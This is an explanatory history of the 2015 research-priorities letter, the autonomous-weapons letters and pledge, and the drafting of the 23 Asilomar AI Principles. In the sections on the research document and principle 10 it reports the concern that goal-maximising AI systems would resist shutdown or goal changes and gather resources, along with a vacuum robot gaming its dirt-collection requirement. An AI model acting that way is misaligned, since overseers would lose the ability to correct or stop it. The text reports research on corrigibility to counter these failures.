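# The Asilomar AI Principles and the Open Letters and Pledges on AI Safety, 2015 to 2018

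## The people, organisations and texts involved

Between January 2015 and July 2018, tens of thousands of people signed five public statements about artificial intelligence (AI). An open letter of January 2015 recommended research on making AI safe and useful. The Asilomar AI Principles of January 2017 are 23 short statements on how people should develop AI. They are named after the California conference grounds where their drafters met, and where biologists had debated the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The other three texts, two letters and a pledge, concern lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without a human deciding on each attack. The signers included people who ran, or would soon found, the companies that now train the most capable AI models.

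The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, was involved in all five texts. The institute's *Our history* dates its launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to May 2014 and credits its founding to the members of its board. *Our people* names five of them: the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Krakovna coordinated volunteers in the early days, and paid staff came later. *About us* gives the institute's mission as steering powerful technologies, including AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, away from extreme, large-scale risks.

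### Why AI risk drew attention in 2014 and 2015

Large companies had begun to buy AI start-ups. In January 2014 Google agreed to buy DeepMind, a British start-up, for a price that press reports put between $400 million and $500 million, according to the news story *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). DeepMind had a staff of about 50. Google was paying for scarce expertise, judging by an estimate that the Montreal researcher Yoshua Bengio gave to MIT Technology Review. He said there were only about 50 experts worldwide in deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data), and about a dozen of them worked at DeepMind. The deal also included a plan for an ethics board on AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, so at least one leading company was considering AI ethics a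 year before the first open letter.

Google's rivals were hiring too. Facebook had set up a deep learning group and recruited Yann LeCun of New York University to run it. *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup* (2014) reported that Baidu, the Chinese internet company, had hired Andrew Ng of Stanford as chief scientist in May 2014, with laboratories in Sunnyvale and Beijing. The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016) listed Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu among the giants racing to expand in AI, and cited an estimate that technology giants had spent about $8.5 billion on deals in 2015, four times the figure for 2010. OpenAI and Anthropic, which matter a great deal later on, did not yet exist in 2014. OpenAI started in December 2015, after the first two letters, and Anthropic in 2021, after all five texts.

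Public warnings came from outside the companies. On 1 May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the release of a Hollywood film to publish an article in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They argued that no physical law prevents machines from outdoing the human brain, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. In their view, the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. They complained that hardly anybody outside four small non-profits was doing serious research on the problem. One of the four was the Future of Life Institute, so Tegmark was recommending his own organisation. The article also mentioned autonomous weapons and the campaign for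 a treaty against them. It therefore covered both subjects of the institute's five later statements, long-term control and weapons, before any of them was published.

Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, brought the worry about AI to a much larger audience. Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* that, at an MIT symposium in October 2014, Musk called AI potentially the "biggest existential threat" to mankind and compared building it to summoning a demon. He also asked for an international regulatory framework. Few of the academics who later signed the institute's letters would have chosen such words, which do not appear in the first letter.

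### The five texts

The table gives the date on which each text became public and, in the last column, an early and a later count of signatures.

| Text | What the signers ask | Of whom | Who could sign | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities letter, January 2015 | More research on making AI "robust and beneficial" | Nobody by name; in effect AI researchers and their funders | Individuals | Over 70 at release; later 11,251 |
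| Autonomous weapons letter, July 2015 | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Nobody by name in the text; the press release names the United Nations (UN) | Individuals, listed either as AI and robotics researchers or as other endorsers | Over 12,700 within about a day; later 34,378 |
| Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017 | That AI research and development follow 23 general statements | Mostly nobody by name; a few statements mention researchers, designers or developers | Individuals, listed in the same two groups | 3,542 in an older count; later 5,720 |
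| Company founders' letter to the UN, August 2017 | Ways to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons and to protect civilians | States party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Founders and directors of AI and robotics companies | 116 at release; 126 four days later |
| Lethal autonomous weapons pledge, July 2018 | No part in, or support for, making, trading or using such weapons; also laws against them | The signers themselves; governments | Organisations and individuals | Over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals at release; later 5,218 in all |

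Of these documents, only the founders' letter addresses, in its text, a specific body with the power to act, namely the states that belong to a treaty restricting particular kinds of conventional weapon. The pledge is the only one in which the signers promise anything about their own conduct. A researcher who signed the first letter, for example, agreed that certain research was worth doing but did not commit to doing it.

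The Future of Life Institute's role also varied. Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced the 2015 weapons letter at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. The institute helped to organise the letter, and its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) describes the continuing work as hosting, checking signatures and managing the list. Walsh himself collected the company founders' signatures in 2017, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots*. The institute ran the 2018 pledge, and Walsh was another key organiser.

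The press release for the founders' letter called for a ban, but the letter itself "is more circumspect", as Morris (2017) noted that day. The institute's *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2017) nonetheless described the letter as a call for a ban.

### Dates and signature counts

Some dates now shown on these texts do not match the events. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is dated 28 October 2015, but the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge had already reproduced the whole letter on 11 January, in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The page for the 2015 weapons letter is dated 9 February 2016, but a note on it gives the announcement date as 28 July 2015.

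The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is dated 11 August 2017, about seven months after the conference in early January. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard criticised the principles in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), dated 1 February 2017. Taken at face value, the institute's date would place his criticism before the principles were published.

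The dates given for the last two texts, by contrast, are too early. The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) is dated 20 August, but the signers wrote "today (August 21, 2017)" in it. The difference is probably because the letter was released in Melbourne, where the day begins earlier than in Europe or America. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) is dated 6 June 2018, and the institute's history also places it in June. But Tegmark announced it in Stockholm on 18 July, according to Conn's (2018) press release, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*. The page may have gone up early to collect names, since more than 160 organisations had already signed by the day of the announcement. The announcement date is safer for judging who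 influenced whom, because a six-week difference can reverse the order of two documents.

Signature counts also cause confusion, because people can go on signing for years. CSER counted over 70 signers of the research letter on 11 January 2015. When the journal of the main American AI society reprinted it later that year as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor put the number at nearly 7,000. The Future of Life Institute's page for the letter now gives "over 8,000" in its body and 11,251 at its head. The head of the principles page shows 5,720, but an older sentence further down gives 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others, a total of 3,542. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported that over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 others had signed the weapons letter by 29 July 2015. A copy circulated by the Campaign to Stop Killer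 Robots (2015) gave 20,171, and the institute's list of all its letters, *FLI Open Letters*, now gives 34,378.

Most signers were not AI researchers. People in AI or robotics accounted for 2,981 of the 20,171 names on the weapons letter, about 15 per cent. Their share was higher for the principles, at 1,797 out of 5,720, or just under a third, according to the encyclopaedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. A person whose name is on a list today may not have signed at the start, which matters when that person is a company head whose position changed in between.

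The number of signatories reported for the founders' letter rose from 116 to 126 within days, but the institute's page shows 110. The list on that page has 110 lines and names nearly 140 people, because many lines include several founders of one company. The 110 is evidently a count of entries, which is closer to a count of companies than of people. For the pledge, early reports give separate figures for organisations and individuals. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, still did so when it reported over 230 organisations and over 3,000 individuals. The institute's later figure of 5,218 combines the two.

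### Terms

An *open letter* is a public statement that gathers signatures and usually asks others to act. In the founders' letter, for example, the signers appealed to the member states of a UN treaty. A *principle* is a general statement of how something ought to be done, with no named responsible party, deadline or test. The eighteenth Asilomar principle, for example, is "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It doesn't specify who must avoid the arms race or how to tell whether one has begun. A *pledge* is a statement in which signers make promises about their own conduct. The signers of the 2018 text promised not to take part in or support developing, making, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons, and observers can later check whether they kept that promise.

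Individual signatories sign in their own names, which does not commit their organisations. A corporate signatory is an organisation that signs as a body. DeepMind's co-founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, signed the 2017 letter as founders. In 2018 Google DeepMind signed the pledge as an organisation, and Hassabis signed it as well. Musk signed the pledge personally, which placed no obligation on Tesla or SpaceX.

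All five texts belong to what lawyers call *soft law*, norms that set expectations but that no court or regulator enforces directly. Under the twenty-second Asilomar principle, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves "must" be subject to strict safety and control measures, but that principle is soft law too. Soft law can still have effects, for example through reputation or because a legislator later borrows the wording.

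Three further terms come from a later period. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as OpenAI does today. In 2023 such companies began to publish *safety frameworks*, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Most of these frameworks are based on *capability thresholds*, defined levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A developer might set one at the point where a model could give real help to someone with only basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. A threshold is more specific than a principle about who must act (the developer) and when (after a test result), but the developer usually writes the test and can rewrite it.

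### Documented links and similarities

Several ideas in the texts of 2015 to 2018 appear again in later company policies and legislation, which does not by itself show that the early texts influenced them. A connection is described here as a *documented link* if the later text cites the earlier one or the later text's authors say they drew on it, and otherwise as a *similarity*.

According to the Future of Life Institute, California adopted legislation on 30 August 2018 that supported the Asilomar principles by name. The legislators' source is therefore clear, but the adoption alone does not show whether anything in California changed as a result.

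An article in The Independent in May 2014 contains the remark that "everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence". The research letter of January 2015 repeats this remark and the sentence after it almost word for word. Hawking and Russell signed the letter and Tegmark was its contact person, so hardly anyone would doubt that one text grew out of the other. But the letter does not cite the article, so under the strict definition above the connection is only a similarity, though an unusually strong one. Most of the parallels between the Asilomar principles and later safety frameworks are much weaker. The texts share an idea but word it differently, and engineers in other industries had often used the idea for decades (for example, that precautions should grow with the danger). A company may have taken it from Asilomar, from the rules for biological laboratories,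 or from staff who had read neither.

Berke, Herzog and colleagues, acting as a conference secretariat, adopted a separate set of "Asilomar Principles" in April 2026. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026) does not refer to the 23 principles of 2017, despite the shared name.

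## The 2015 open letter on research priorities

The Future of Life Institute held a private conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers kept the press away and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee, five of whom worked for companies: DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman; Peter Norvig of Google; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Estimates of attendance range from about 70 to about 80 people.

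The programme covered the economy, the law, the route to human-level AI, and whether an "intelligence explosion" (AI that improves itself ever faster until it far surpasses people) was "science or fiction". Hassabis spoke on human-level AI. Elon Musk spoke on the intelligence explosion, in the same session as Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before. Google's general counsel sat on the legal panel. By the end "essentially everyone had signed the open letter", according to the institute's own review of its year, the newsletter *2015* (Conn, 2015).

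### The argument of the letter

The letter, as published by the Future of Life Institute, begins by describing progress in AI. For about twenty years, researchers had focused on intelligent agents, systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them. Shared theory, more data and more computing power had then led to successes in speech recognition, image classification, translation and driverless vehicles.

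The signers describe a "virtuous cycle" that begins once such abilities leave the laboratory and start to earn revenue. Even a small improvement is then worth a great deal, so companies invest in more research, which yields more improvements. The signers see a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily, and they expect its effect on society to grow. They think the possible benefits are huge, with an end to disease and poverty conceivable, and therefore call for research on how to obtain them while avoiding "potential pitfalls".

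The signers say the field had until then mostly worked on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose", which make a system better at pursuing a goal, whatever the goal is. They recommend more research on making capable systems robust and beneficial, and they state the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

The "must" in that line describes what the research is for. The signers did not say what a developer should do with a system that fails the test. Their argument does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence, a word that does not appear in the letter. The argument's weakest point is probably the virtuous cycle. If small improvements are worth large sums, a company also has a reason to rush past safety work, and the letter does not discuss that possibility.

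### The research document

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drafted the research document that the Future of Life Institute attached to the letter. Hassabis, Horvitz and others commented on it. The document consists largely of open questions, and the drafters stressed that their examples were not a complete list.

The short-term part starts with economics. The drafters asked which jobs machines would take over and in what order, whether the losses would fall unevenly by race, class and gender, and whether measures such as GDP per head would still capture what was happening in the economy. Under law and ethics, they pointed out that if driverless cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the makers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". They also asked how a car should weigh a small chance of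 injuring someone against near-certain damage to property, and whether a ban on autonomous weapons could be enforced. Future of Life Institute founder Tegmark and his co-authors published a version in a journal later that year, after the July letter on weapons. It adds the question of whether oppressors or terrorists would come to favour such weapons.

The drafters then set out four technical questions about how a system can go wrong.

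*Verification* concerns the question "Did I build the system right?", or whether someone can prove that the system meets its formal specification. The paper's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which engineers have checked mathematically against its specification to give a strong guarantee against crashes. AI systems are harder to verify. A robot works in surroundings that its designer knows only in part, and if it learns, its behaviour changes after the designer has finished.

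*Validity* is the question "Did I build the right system?" A proof about an AI agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The proof can be correct and the result still bad, either because φ is false or because ψ was the wrong requirement. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner tells it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own container. It will meet the requirement by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The owner should have asked for a clean floor. No proof will catch this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

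*Security* is about deliberate manipulation by outsiders. The examples given are Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used software, and a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA to build hardware and software in which such flaws would be rarer. *Control* is about what people can do once a faulty system is running: "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" The example here is a driverless car handing the wheel back to a person.

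### What it proposed on long-term control

The long-term part applies the same four questions to systems that could outperform people at most mental tasks. It justifies this by comparison with home insurance, which people buy even though their houses will probably not burn down. It also cites Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933.

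The drafters worried about control because a system that picks whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't complete the task once it is off. For the same reason, it would resist changes to its goals and tend to gather resources, which are useful for almost any task. The drafters recommended work on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist shutdown or correction, and suggested that researchers might achieve this by designing a suitable utility function (the numerical score of outcomes that a system tries to maximise). They also suggested giving systems goals of limited scope and experimenting on simple systems that already show these unwanted tendencies.

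Other proposals bear less directly on control. One was to build secure "containers" for systems whose behaviour nobody yet trusts. Another was to let systems infer what people want by observing them, since writing out human preferences in full looked hopeless. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" notes that nobody could yet turn even a body of law into a utility function. It also identifies a particular difficulty with AI that rewrites itself, which is that Gödel's incompleteness results prevent a system from proving, in the obvious way, that a successor as powerful as itself reasons correctly.

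The drafters addressed the intelligence explosion by quoting a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society in the field, had convened in 2008 and 2009. The panel reported "overall skepticism" but saw value in more research. All of these are topics for study, and the drafters proposed no limit on building any kind of system.

### Who signed from industry

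The Future of Life Institute lists the following signers with the posts they held at the time.

| Company | Signers and posts |
|---|---|
| DeepMind (owned by Google) | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founders |
| Google | Peter Norvig, director of research; Geoffrey Hinton, also of the University of Toronto; Ilya Sutskever, AI researcher |
| Facebook | Yann LeCun, head of the AI laboratory |
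| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz, research director; Christopher Bishop, distinguished scientist |
| IBM | Guruduth Banavar, vice-president for cognitive computing |
| NVIDIA | Jen-Hsun Huang, chief executive |
| SpaceX and Tesla | Elon Musk |

They may not all have signed at once. On 11 January, CSER mentioned Norvig, Horvitz, Musk and DeepMind's founders, but not LeCun, Hinton, Banavar or Huang. Judging by the press release reproduced in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), research leaders from Facebook and IBM had signed by 1 July. The citation for the AAAI magazine's reprint of the letter listed ten signers as authors, including DeepMind's three founders.

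Signing required very little of these people. The letter rules out no line of work, so the head of a laboratory could sign it without changing the laboratory's budget. Much of the recommended research was also in the companies' commercial interest, since a car that does something its maker did not intend is a defective product. The signers did not have to agree about the danger, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the control of superintelligent AI, signed it. So did Bart Selman of Cornell, who regarded an AI takeover as a minor concern. The list of signers is good evidence that leading researchers thought such work worth doing, but much weaker evidence of how worried they were.

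### The press and the signers' replies

Many journalists read the letter as a warning. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained that news outlets had presented it as a call to protect humanity from machines and to rein in AI research. The article singled out CNET and the BBC, neither of which had quoted anyone who worked on the text, and called the letter itself "a pretty bloodless affair". A few days later, Engadget published *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* (2015), whose title refers to the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films.

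Selman told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm this sort of coverage and to draw attention to nearer problems. He was concerned about systems that reach fairly general goals in ways nobody anticipated. For example, a mortgage lender's software might break privacy law by digging into an applicant's data. He thought superintelligence was a research question for "a few people". The institute's Victoria Krakovna was alarmed that reporters had written about little else. She said the organisers had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines.

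These replies describe the letter more accurately than they describe the institute. The research document covers loss of control at length, and after Musk's donation the Popular Science writer added a note admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The argument with the press continued into the summer. Tom Dietterich, the AAAI's president and a signer, told Etopia News (2015) that CNET's report on the institute's grants was still spreading misleading ideas. In the July press release, Tegmark objected that the *Terminator* scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

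### Musk's donation and the 2015 grants

On 15 January Musk announced that he would give the institute $10 million for research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quoted his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The letter showed that respected researchers shared his concern and gave him a list of work to fund. It is unlikely to have persuaded him of the danger, since he had compared AI to a demon three months earlier. Most of the money was for technical research and the rest for fields such as economics, law and policy, according to CSER (2015).

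The first round of grants was to use $6 million of Musk's gift, at $2 million a year. Nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy, which had made AI risk a priority, added $1,186,000 because it judged that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was one of Open Philanthropy's advisers and sat on the review panel. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners and a total of about $7 million. It kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whatever areas proved most promising. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives the first-round total as $6.5 million.

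The projects followed the research document closely. Three of them, including teams at Berkeley and Oxford, worked on systems that learn people's preferences by watching what they do. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon studied how AI could explain its decisions, and Dietterich studied how a learning system could notice that it had met a situation it was not built for. MIRI planned simple models of corrigible agents. Heather Roff received $136,000 to study human control of weapons, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. The headline shows that the alarmed reading had spread even to the parent body of one of the winners, the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute shared £1 million (about $1.5 million) with CSER for a joint research centre, as the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reported. AI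 Impacts, a small forecasting project, got $49,310. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, estimated that this and a smaller grant would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

The whole grant round came to less than a thousandth of what technology giants reportedly spent on AI deals that year. The organisers told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that this pressure on budgets had led some strong teams to withdraw. It also suspected that the pressure partly explained why deep learning, the technique the companies were paying most to acquire, was under-represented among the winners.

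### Whether the letter made safety research respectable

The institute has made the largest claim for its own work. Conn wrote that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, Nate Soares of MIRI later called the conference a turning point for academic attention to AI risk. Dietterich welcomed the grants on behalf of the AAAI, and his support carries some weight because he led the profession's main society. But Conn worked for the organiser, and both MIRI and Dietterich received grants.

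Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme a year and a half into the projects and was more cautious, although it had helped to pay for them. It believed the grants had made safety research seem more legitimate, but could not tell by how much. The institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended, but funding can produce such activity without changing anyone's opinion. The reviewers had also grown more worried that some applicants would relabel work they had planned anyway. Their best evidence was a single case in which an official at the National Science Foundation, the American government's main funder of basic research, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals.

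*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites the 2015 research priorities document and presents many of its own research directions as approaches to those priorities.

The letter was one of several influences. The AAAI panel had met six years earlier, and Stanford had already announced a hundred-year study of AI that included loss of control. In December 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, gave £10 million for a new centre on the future of intelligence. This was roughly double the institute's whole first round of grants. The letter also had not settled the argument over whether such fears were reasonable. *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), published in TechCrunch that April, accused Musk, Hawking, Bill Gates and Steve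 Wozniak of "poisoning the well" over something they did not understand.

Counts of published papers only weakly support the idea that 2015 was a turning point. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a marked increase from that year, but they counted work on privacy, fairness and explainable AI as safety research. Explainability contributed most of the growth, and they thought the faster-growing topics grew mainly because of near-term applications in areas such as medicine and transport. Topics closer to long-term control, such as whether people can interrupt a system, attracted much less work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) dates the growth from 2016 and attributes part of it to the spread of deep learning, which would have happened without the letter. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found only 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of all papers accepted at the venues it covers.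 The share reached 6.4 per cent in 2025, and rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, at least eight years after the letter.

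## How the 23 Asilomar principles were written and what they say

### The conference of January 2017

The Future of Life Institute held "Beneficial AI 2017" at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California, from 5 to 8 January 2017. Just before the conference, researchers funded by the institute's grant programme presented their work at a two-day workshop. AI safety had become somewhat more respectable since 2015, but apparently not everywhere. Scott Siskind, a psychiatrist and blogger who attended, wrote in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) that one of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo" on the subject. The talk included a story about a postdoctoral researcher who hid his interest in AI safety from his professor, and later found out that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else.

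The Future of Life Institute describes its conferences as "invite-only". IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, put the number of participants at 150. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), an article criticizing the principles, gives a figure of over 1,000. This is probably a mistake, because the group photograph and list of absentees that Conn (2017) published in *Beneficial AI 2017* cover fewer than 160 people.

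About one guest in six came from DeepMind, Google or OpenAI. The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) include ten people from DeepMind, among them all three founders, and eight from Google and its parent company Alphabet. Eight worked for OpenAI, had co-founded it or were about to join, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark. Facebook's Yann LeCun and Baidu's Andrew Ng attended, as did staff from IBM, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Toyota. Most of the other guests were academics or worked for non-profits. The director of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, also attended.

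The guests were mostly American and European. According to Siskind, those worried about an AI arms race realised during the conference that they lacked good contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers.

Three of the seven members of the scientific organising committee worked for companies: Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, Peter Norvig at Google and Francesca Rossi at IBM. The sponsors were Musk, Jaan Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, Open Philanthropy and a research centre on brains and machines, with no AI company among them.

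Friday's talks and panels were mainly about the economy, Saturday's about human-level AI and superintelligence, and Sunday's about law and ethics. Siskind thought this order was deliberate, and that the less controversial topics gave sceptics a respectable reason to attend the afternoon on superintelligence.

The organisers published talks only with the speaker's approval, and conference policy discouraged guests from reporting who had said what. As a result, hardly anything is on record about who argued for which wording.

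### How the organisers drafted the principles

The organisers wanted to find out whether AI researchers shared a vision for AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they started from existing reports on AI's opportunities and threats, and compiled a long list of views on how people should manage the technology. They looked for overlaps and reduced the list to draft principles. Before the conference, they surveyed the guests at length for improvements and additions, and revised the list heavily.

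At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list in breakout sessions, scheduled for two hours after lunch on Friday and another two on Saturday. The groups proposed new principles and better versions of existing ones, in several cases competing versions of the same principle.

Siskind called most of the material "generic platitudes" but enjoyed the arguments. A Harvard professor moderated his table, explained the moral reasoning behind each suggestion and led the group to what seemed, in hindsight, the obviously correct answer. Siskind heard that some people elsewhere rolled their eyes at the project, while others became very invested in it. At some tables the guests "did everything short of come to blows". These differences suggest that a table's feedback depended partly on its moderator. Gizmodo also reported that the discussions were often contentious and that a high level of consensus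 emerged only later.

Finally, the organisers surveyed all the guests on every version of every principle. They kept 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90 per cent of the participants.

The institute's account doesn't include vote shares or rejected wordings, so outsiders cannot trace a principle from its first draft to its last. The closest thing to an earlier version is in the conference programme, where three session questions resemble parts of the second principle. The Sunday session was about updating "legal systems, international treaties and algorithms", but the principle mentions only legal systems and adds the management of AI's risks. The economics session was about growing richer through automation "without leaving people lacking income or purpose". In the principle, this became "while maintaining people's resources and purpose", which is gentler and vaguer, since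 "resources" need not mean an income. The organisers may have made these changes just to save space, but leaving out treaties removed the only item that would have required governments to negotiate.

### What the 90 per cent rule did to the content

With 150 people voting, 16 objections were enough to reject a version of a principle. If a group had proposed that companies spend a tenth of their AI budgets on safety research, guests who thought a twentieth was plenty would have voted against it, and some who wanted a fifth might have too. The second principle as adopted is that investments in AI "should be accompanied by funding for research on ensuring its beneficial use", which both camps can accept because it contains no figure.

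The rule therefore favours wording that people with opposed views can each read in their own way. An example is the nineteenth principle, on not assuming firm upper limits to what AI will be able to do. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it because he disliked unjustified assumptions of any kind. But it bothered him because he took it to imply that superhuman AI was close, an idea he thought distracted people from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported it because he wanted researchers to assume that AI will become as capable as it possibly can, much as cryptographers plan for the worst case. Both men signed, although they would probably disagree about how much money or staff time to spend on superintelligence.

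The survey also did not measure how much people cared, so a guest who found a principle harmless counted as much as one who found it vital. Requiring 90 per cent support for each principle also guaranteed very little about support for the whole list. If every principle had exactly 90 per cent support, and a guest's view of one had no bearing on the next, the share of guests supporting all 23 would be 0.9 to the power of 23, or about 9 per cent. The real share was surely much higher, because some principles must have had more support than the minimum and people who object to one statement often object to similar ones.

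The rule still suited the organisers' aims. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), they hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". A very high bar for agreement is a sensible way to find common ground, but it tends to remove the details that would settle a dispute, so it is a poor way to write rules of conduct. The rule was probably not the only reason the text is so general, since the organisers had already condensed many views into broad statements before anyone voted.

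The 90 per cent figure also covers only the people who attended. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Gizmodo that the organisers hoped to involve very diverse groups while grounding the process in the knowledge of people who build AI.

### Research issues: principles 1 to 5

The final text published by the Future of Life Institute has three groups of principles. The first is about how researchers and their funders should work.

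Under principle 1, the goal of AI research should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". This continues the 2015 letter's complaint that most AI techniques were neutral about their purpose. Principle 2, on funding, is the longest of the 23 because it includes four sample research questions. Three come from the conference sessions. The fourth is which values AI should be aligned with, and what legal and ethical status it should have.

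Principle 3 calls for "constructive and healthy exchange" between AI researchers and policy-makers, and principle 4 for a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers and developers. Neither covers what a company should do when openness conflicts with trade secrets, or when publishing a result would help someone misuse it. Principle 5 opposes cutting corners on safety to win a race.

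### Ethics and values: principles 6 to 18

The second group is the largest and most varied. It starts with safety and the need to understand what a system has done. Principle 6 is that AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their working lives, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". The qualification matters because verification is much harder for systems that learn, as the 2015 research document had explained.

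Principle 7 is that if an AI system causes harm, it "should be possible to ascertain why". It doesn't specify who should be able to find out, so a company could comply by investigating an accident and keeping the results to itself. Principle 8 goes further for the courts, where a system involved in a judicial decision should give a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit. Siskind reported that opacity came up repeatedly at the conference, and he illustrated the problem with a prisoner who asks why he was denied parole and is told that nobody knows or can find out. A loan applicant rejected by a bank's software is in much the same position, but principle 8 does not cover that case.

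Principle 9 describes the designers and builders of advanced AI as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use and misuse, with "a responsibility and opportunity" to shape those implications. This responsibility is moral and does not amount to legal liability, so a builder could accept it in full and still argue in court that the user was to blame.

Principle 10, on value alignment, is technically the most demanding in the group. Designers should build highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". Anca Dragan of Berkeley explained the worry behind it. She expected robots to optimise whatever people told them to, not to revolt, so people had to specify the right thing.

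Nobody in 2017 knew how to give such an assurance. By Siskind's account, the most advanced approach discussed at Asilomar was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's values from what they do. This is difficult because people often act against their own values. They also don't have consistent numerical preferences, so a system that assumes they do could predict their behaviour well and still get their morality badly wrong.

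A related idea was to make the system uncertain about its goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries to collect as much reward as possible, and being switched off would prevent it from collecting more. If it instead treats the reward as evidence about what people want, it has less reason to resist, because the person switching it off may understand human values better than it does. The technical guests thought this was possible but that it would require rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up.

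Francesca Rossi of IBM called principle 10 the one closest to her heart, but she wanted it broadened to cover systems that work closely with people and leave the final decision to them. Most companies used AI this way at the time. Under principle 11, AI systems should be compatible with "human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity". The principle does not rank these for cases where, say, a local custom conflicts with an individual right.

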